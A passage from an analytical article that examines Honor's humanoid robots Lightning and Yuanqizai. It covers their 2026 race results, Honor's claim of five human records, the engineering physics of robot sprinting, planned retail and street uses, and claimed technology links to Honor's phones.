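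| 26 August | 100 m, final | 8.83 s | 8.64 s |

Lightning ran its best-known time, 9.32 seconds, in what Majumdar calls a practice race (*Chinese robot beats Usain Bolt's 100m world record*, 2026). A Tiangong Ultra ran the same time in the heats, despite a poor start.

The two models first raced each other at the opening ceremony on 22 August. Tiangong Ultra won in 9.39 seconds and Lightning came second, according to Yicai Global's *Androids Shatter Human Records at Second Humanoid Robots Olympics in Beijing* (2026). The city government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Underway in Beijing* (2026) counts the race as part of the preliminary round, but Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026) calls it a demonstration.

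Lightning almost certainly ran its 40.6-second 400 m in a heat, because Honor announced the time on the evening of 22 August and the final took place the next day. Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026) reports that Tiangong Ultra won the final in 38.15 seconds and that three Lightnings from different teams took the other places. Another Tiangong Ultra, from the Tianzhuo team, won the 1500 m, in which the first six robots all beat the human record of 3:26.00.

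A Tiangong Ultra won the 100 m final in 8.64 seconds. Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026) names X-Humanoid as the maker, and the government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026) lists the team as Tianjiao. The Associated Press first published the winning time as 8.84 seconds and later corrected it. The incorrect time is a hundredth of a second from Lightning's 8.83 seconds, so it is easy to credit Lightning with the win by mistake.

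Lightning probably came third. Tiangong Ultra robots won both gold and silver, according to Xinhua's *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026), so Lightning could have won bronze at best. A caption in 新华网's *8秒64，机器人“百米飞人赛”实现突破* (2026) lists the bronze medallist as a team called Fenghuo Shandian. The caption doesn't name the robot's maker, but *shandian* is Lightning's Chinese name.

Guo Yijie, who leads development of Tiangong Ultra, told Global Times after the heats that Lightning started and accelerated faster, but that Tiangong had a higher top speed and caught up in the second half. A higher gear ratio in Lightning's legs would produce this pattern. Neither company has published its ratios, and differences in software or motors could have the same effect.

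Honor's smaller humanoid, Yuanqizai, raced in a separate group for small robots. 凤凰网科技 reports that it ran the fastest 100 m heat in 12.02 seconds and came second in the 400 m final in 48.47 seconds.

### The claim of five human records

On the evening of 23 August, Honor announced on the social network Weibo that Lightning had broken five human world records. Only two of the five results came from the Games, although Zeng attributes all five to the Games.

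| Honor's figure | Where Lightning achieved it | Human best | Fastest humanoid by 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half marathon, 50:26 | April race | 57:20 | remote-controlled Lightning, 48:19 |
| 1500 m, 2:30 | the Games, round not stated | 3:26.00 | Tiangong Ultra, 2:21.64 |
| 400 m, 39.45 s | final at the Games | 43.03 s | Tiangong Ultra, 38.15 s |
| 100 m, 9.32 s | pre-competition test | 9.58 s | Tiangong Ultra, 8.64 s |
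| Peak speed, 14.5 m/s | the same test | about 12.4 m/s | unclear |

If only times are compared, the claim holds for the half marathon, the 400 m and the 1500 m, because Lightning ran those times in organised races. The evidence for the 100 m was weaker when Honor made the announcement, because the company hasn't said how it timed the test or who checked it. Two days later, Lightning ran the 100 m in 8.94 seconds in competition, which removed the doubt about its ability.

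Peak speed is the least certain of the five. Athletics has no official world record for it, and the human figure in the table is an estimate of Usain Bolt's top speed in his 2009 race. Honor hasn't published how it measured Lightning's peak speed, which would be higher if measured over one or two strides than if averaged over 10 m. The reported figure is compatible with Lightning's 100 m time, which requires an average of 10.7 m/s from a standing start.

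The list also combines results from different machines, so no single version of Lightning achieved all five. The half-marathon winner had 0.95 m legs, while the August robots had 1.05 m legs. By the time Honor published the list, Tiangong Ultra had already run faster in the 400 m and 1500 m and had matched the 9.32-second time.

### Running into the wall

The Tianzhuo team's Tiangong Ultra lost its balance right after its 9.39-second run on 22 August and crashed hard into the buffer wall beyond the finish. The crash is easy to misattribute to Lightning, which was in the same race and had run a similar time in testing.

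Associated Press' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) reports that several robots in the final, including the champion, also ran into a padded barrier. Sparks flew from some, staff sprayed the fallen machines with fire extinguishers, and almost all the robots left on stretchers.

Lightning seems to have been an exception. 凤凰网科技's *荣耀机器人闪电百米大战跑出8秒83，刷新可靠性上限* (2026) reports that it stood steadily after the finish. The article reads like promotion for Honor, but a 新华网 photo caption offers some support by describing the third-placed robot greeting spectators after the race. If several Lightnings ran in the final, others may still have fallen.

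A 60 kg robot running at 14.5 m/s is hard to stop because it has about 6,300 joules of kinetic energy, as much as it would gain by falling almost 11 m. Braking at 4 m/s² would take 26 m, and the legs would have to push against the direction of travel without tipping the body over. If the robot instead hits a padded wall, and the wall and the robot's structure give way by half a metre in total, its average deceleration is 21 g.

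Gao Dawei, an engineer with another team racing Tiangong Ultra, told Xinhua that his team had accepted a compromise to get maximum performance. A team that relies on a wall to stop its robot doesn't have to train it to brake or slow it down before the line. That is sensible in a race with a padded barrier but would be unacceptable anywhere else. Jonathan Hurst, who had welcomed the April race as a turning point, told the Associated Press that true progress would show in warehouses and factories, where humanoids "do work autonomously for hours".

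### How a sprint differs from a half marathon

A sprint tests how much power a robot can deliver at once. Suppose Lightning accelerated steadily to 14.5 m/s in its 9.32-second test and then held that speed. It would have reached top speed after about 4.8 seconds, accelerating at 3 m/s². At the end of that phase, a 60 kg robot needs

60 kg × 3 m/s² × 14.5 m/s ≈ 2,600 W

just to gain speed. Air resistance adds perhaps 500 to 700 W, because the power it takes grows with the cube of speed. The total is about eight times De's estimate of 400 W for the whole robot at half-marathon pace, even before losses in the motors and gears.

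The battery has to supply this power without its voltage collapsing, but it needs little capacity, because even drawing 5,000 W for an entire 8.83-second race would use about 12 Wh. Guo told Beijing News that rising power demands had forced robot makers to improve the reliability of their control and power boards, and that the power supply had to discharge at very high power.

Steering matters more in the 400 m and 1500 m, where the robots take bends at speed. Lightning averaged 10.1 m/s in the 400 m final. On a bend with a radius of 36.5 m, as on a standard outdoor track, it would have had to lean inwards by 16 degrees. At 14.5 m/s, the lean would be 30 degrees and the feet would need twice as much grip.

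Lightning averaged 10.0 m/s over 1500 m, almost the same as over 400 m, and Tiangong Ultra was slightly faster over 1500 m than over 400 m. If heat or battery power had been the main limit, both robots should have been slower over the longer distance. The bends and the standing start, which takes up a larger share of a short race, probably limited their speed more.

Heat matters least in the 100 m. Even if sprinting raised the heat from a knee motor to 1,500 W, ten times De's estimate for the half marathon, a 1 kg motor that lost none of this heat would warm by about 33 degrees in an 8.83-second 100 m. It could finish the race safely without cooling. In a 39.45-second 400 m, the same motor would warm by almost 150 degrees. Yang accordingly describes the 100 m as a test of explosive speed and lists heat removal only among the demands of the 400 m.

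## What Honor has said it will do with its robots

Honor says Yuanqizai, the smaller of its two humanoids, is meant for shops and homes, while Lightning is meant to join people at night runs and street sports. By early December 2026 both robots had appeared in public several times, but Honor's product page gave no price or sale date for either.

### Shops, inspection and homes

In its recruiting notice, written after the Barcelona show in March 2026, Honor lists retail stores, "intelligent inspection" and home companionship as uses for its robots. Honor says its robot department "incubates" these applications, a looser commitment than a product plan, and names no customers.

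Honor can most easily start in shops, because it can try a robot in its own stores without finding an outside buyer. It scheduled Yuanqizai as temporary "store manager" of its shop in Yuen Long, Hong Kong, from 25 to 28 June, according to Cho Ting Kwan's *HONOR 人形機械人 元氣仔 殺入香港 四日限定做店長兼跳機械舞* (左定坤, 2026). The robot was to meet customers and dance at set times each day, just as Honor's Magic V6 folding phone went on sale there. Dancing in a shop tests balance and safety near people. To take over part of a shop assistant's job, a robot would also have to fetch stock, handle fragile phones and answer questions correctly.

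The shop plan reportedly covers 5,000 stores. The figure isn't in the recruiting notice or on the product page, and it could mean shops that will get a robot or only shops that might. Putting one robot in each would take about as many machines as AgiBot or Unitree shipped in 2025.

Inspection usually means patrolling a site such as a substation, reading gauges and looking for faults. Two legs are useful on stairs, but four legs or wheels are steadier. Honor is recruiting an engineer to train four-legged and wheeled robots, so it may not intend Yuanqizai for inspection.

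Homes are harder than shops because nobody from Honor would be there to help. Honor calls Yuanqizai "sturdy, stable and safe" on its product page but lists no safety certification there. Household chores would also require capable hands and software that can turn a spoken request into a series of movements. The recruiting notice includes jobs in both areas, which suggests that Honor was still developing these skills in 2026.

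### Lightning at street events

The same product page describes Lightning as "made for active companionship" and "coming soon to urban night runs and street sports". It gives no date or city. While running, the robot would respond to people with light strips and gestures.

A recreational runner who takes six minutes per kilometre moves at 2.8 m/s, about 40% of Lightning's pace in April. Lightning would waste power at that speed if its gearing suits fast running, as De's model suggests. Each battery lasted about 10 km in the half marathon, which Lightning covered in about 25 minutes. The recreational runner would take an hour to run that far. If the computers and sensors draw 200 W, they alone would use 200 Wh in that hour, more than the 168 Wh per battery implied by De's low estimate for the race. A running companion would therefore need a different balance of battery, electronics and gears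 from a racer.

Honor planned to show Lightning running on a city street in Milan on 22 November. Four days earlier, *Milano Half Marathon 2026, oltre 20mila partecipanti e una sorpresa* (Vitetta, 2026) reported that the robot, under the name D1 Flash, would make a special 1.5 km run at the city's half marathon. That is 7% of the full distance and would take about three and a half minutes at Lightning's April pace.

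Lightning didn't run. InfoOggi's *Milano Half Marathon* (2026) reports that rain kept both Honor robots out, and il Giornale's *Alla maratona c’è la pioggia. E l’uomo batte l’umanoide* (2026) cites too much rain, too many complications and too many risks. A report the next day on 凤凰网, a Chinese news site, describes Lightning appearing with the Italian Olympic champion sprinter Filippo Tortu and Yuanqizai attending the prize-giving, but doesn't mention the planned run or its cancellation.

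Il Giornale doesn't identify the complications, but rain reduces grip on asphalt, can scatter a lidar's laser light, and can reach the electronics in a robot's joints. Calling off the run was sensible at an event with about 20,000 participants, and it doesn't show that Lightning would have failed. But a robot for street sports will regularly be exposed to rain, and Honor's product page gives no water-resistance rating.

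Honor's phones do have such ratings. The WIN2, launched a month before the Milan event, is rated IP68, IP69 and IP69K for resistance to dust and water, according to 杭州网's *荣耀推出WIN2系列电竞终端* (2026). Sealing a robot is much harder than sealing a phone, whose case has almost no moving joints. A robot needs seals around shafts that turn thousands of times in a single run, and each seal adds friction.

At the end of November, according to 爱范儿, an Honor robot served as a pacemaker for the first time, at the final of a relay race in China. This is closer to the use Honor promised than the Milan appearance was, although an organised race has staff and a planned route.

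### Industry or consumers?

After the April race, Du Xiaodi of Honor's robot team suggested that Lightning's structure and liquid cooling could be used in industry. The idea is technically reasonable because a robot that lifts boxes for hours must also shed heat and withstand repeated loads.

Honor's emphasis soon changed. On 1 September, TechWeb's *荣耀自研人形机器人亮相马来、沙特 未来将聚焦消费市场* (2026) reported, without naming a speaker, that the company's robot business would focus on the consumer market. Honor could still sell technology to factories, but its main market would have little use for liquid cooling, Lightning's best-known technology. A robot that greets customers or talks to someone at home spends much of its time standing or walking slowly, so it can probably manage with air cooling, and a pump and hoses would only add weight, noise and possible leaks.

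### Prices, orders and production

Honor has given a sale date, price and pre-order count for its Robot Phone, but not for its humanoids. Wang Tianyi (王天逸, 2026) reports in *荣耀发布“全球首款机器人手机”，起售价9999元* that the phone went on sale on 18 August at 9,999 yuan, or 12,999 yuan with more memory. Chief executive Li Jian said at the launch that Honor had more than 400,000 pre-orders, according to 东方财富网's *荣耀发布全球首款机器人手机* (2026). If every pre-order became a sale at the lower price, sales would total about 4 billion yuan.

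That figure concerns a phone, though it could easily be misread as demand for robots. The half-marathon organisers promised the winner industrial orders worth only about as much as 100 Robot Phones.

Honor's spending on humanoids is equally hard to isolate. 钛媒体's *十年蜕变之作，荣耀Magic9系列写下越级答案*, a promotional commentary on Honor's phones, includes robots in the company's $10 billion plan, along with phones, computers and wearables, but gives no separate amount for robots.

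A person from Honor told Yang Liang in August that the company "has production lines" and can quickly reuse its experience in hardware, manufacturing and algorithms for robots. This doesn't establish that Honor has a line for humanoids. Honor has production lines for phones, and its test equipment, quality control and purchasing would help with robots. But a humanoid has large moving joints that workers must assemble, calibrate and test under load, and a phone production line isn't equipped for that.

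Other Chinese companies have delivered far more robots than Honor. According to Omdia, AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000 in 2025, and UBTech shipped roughly 1,000. Honor had not yet shown a humanoid of its own that year.

Honor has some advantages over these companies, including phone shops, repair services and a brand that consumers already know. But its rivals have thousands of robots in customers' hands, which reveal faults that a small racing team may never see.

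### What the Magic9 and WIN2 share with Lightning

Honor has linked its Magic9 and WIN2 phone series to Lightning. Its staff made the Magic9 claim on 23 August, during the Humanoid Robot Games. On 20 October, the day before the WIN2 launch, the company promised that the WIN2 phones would use core technology "of the same origin" as Lightning's to stay stable under heavy load, 凤凰网 reports. Honor did not name a shared part or method in either statement.

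The phones have large batteries, and some have fans. The table combines figures from 杭州网 and Zhang Junda's *荣耀Magic9系列发布* (张俊达, 2026). The energy column assumes 3.8 volts, typical for a phone battery.

| Phone | Battery | Energy (calculated) | Fans | Starting price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic9 Pro Max | 8,800 mAh | 33 Wh | none | 6,499 yuan |
| Magic9 | 8,000 mAh | 30 Wh | none | 4,999 yuan |
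| Magic9 超能版 | 11,000 mAh | 42 Wh | one, up to 30,000 rpm | 4,499 yuan |
| WIN2 | 10,100 mAh | 38 Wh | two | 4,999 yuan after subsidy |
| WIN RT2 | 12,070 mAh | 46 Wh | one | 3,149 yuan after subsidy |

Even at De's low estimate of 336 Wh for the race, Lightning used as much energy as eight of the largest Magic9 batteries hold. How fast the batteries discharge is a more important difference. At an October briefing, Honor claimed more than five hours of steady gaming on WIN2 phones, 凤凰网 reports. If the WIN2 achieves this on one charge, it draws less than 8 W on average. A Lightning battery that was nearly empty after 25 minutes would have discharged about 12 times as fast as the phone's, relative to its capacity.

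Phone makers want as much energy as possible in a thin case. Zhang Junda reports that Honor's newest battery reaches 1,000 Wh per litre with a high silicon content. Lightning needs high-power cells instead, so Honor could share monitoring software and test methods between its phones and the robot more easily than it could share cells.

The Magic9's battery also draws more obviously on an earlier folding phone, the Magic V6, than on Lightning. 钛媒体 traces the battery's development through that phone before crediting the robot with improvements to endurance and cooling. Honor's launch text, reposted by 可爱的春雷王 (2026) in *超清双2亿，掌中电影机，荣耀Magic9 系列发布*, is consistent with this history because it presents the battery as new to the company's non-folding flagships.

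The cooling claim is weakest for the Magic9, because two of its three models have no fan. 杭州网 explains that one fan in the WIN2 blows at the hot area around the processor and the other at the vapour chamber. Honor says the system can cool the phone by 10 °C in 50 seconds. A small fan and the small pump in Lightning's cooling loop both need a fast, durable rotor, but this isn't evidence of a shared design.

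The timing makes a direct transfer even less likely. The Magic9 went on sale on 28 September, 36 days after Honor staff praised the technology tested at the Games. Phone makers settle the battery, casing and cooling months before mass production, so the August races came too late to affect those parts of the Magic9. Honor could still have used lessons from Lightning's earlier development.

Honor's wording allows for all this, because its staff said Lightning's technology came from the Magic phones and returned to them. A battery developed for one phone and improved for the next could fit that description, and so could a fan "of the same origin" as an earlier cooling part. The claims may be true in this broad sense, but they give a buyer no reason to think the phone contains anything designed for Lightning.

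### A development programme or an advertisement?

Racing could be worthwhile for Honor even if no part of Lightning ends up in a product. A race has a fixed deadline and produces a result that outsiders can compare. It exposes weak joints, poor cooling and bad control settings much faster than a stage demonstration. Yuanqizai, Honor's general-purpose robot, also raced, so Honor could test it alongside the specialized Lightning. Engineers can also reuse heat simulations, training software and test methods for a robot with quite different proportions.

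The Robot Phone, whose camera arm uses technology from the wider robot project, is the best evidence that the project has produced something Honor can sell. But Honor showed the phone at the CES trade show in January 2026, three months before Lightning won its first half marathon, so the phone supports the case for robotics research more than the case for racing.

Much of Lightning's public schedule followed Honor's marketing. The company showed both robots in Malaysia and Saudi Arabia around the end of August. TechWeb's article on that tour then turns to Honor's phone sales, including a share of more than half of Malaysia's folding-phone market in the second quarter. In October, the day before the WIN2 launch, Lightning appeared at the Great Wall with the runners Sabastian Sawe and Zhao Jiaju, who both hold promotional titles at Honor. 凤凰网's Milan report describes the robots' visit as part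 of the company's global branding as well as a display of its technical strength.

This publicity may well have been valuable. Elon Musk reposted a video of Lightning's sprint in August, which gave Honor attention that a phone launch rarely gets. 钛媒体 reports that first-hour sales of the Magic9 series were 208% higher than the previous series', but the new phones had different cameras, batteries and prices, so the increase can't be credited to the robot.

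Honor most likely wanted both engineering skills and publicity from its humanoid. For publicity alone, it could have put its logo on a bought robot, as it nearly did with the Unitree machine in 2025, and avoided the cost of a 200-person team. Instead, it developed its own humanoid and rebuilt it within four months. By December 2026, the publicity was much easier to document than the skills. The skills will be easier to judge if Yuanqizai goes on sale, because engineers could then take one apart and compare its joints, electronics and cooling with what Honor has disclosed about Lightning.
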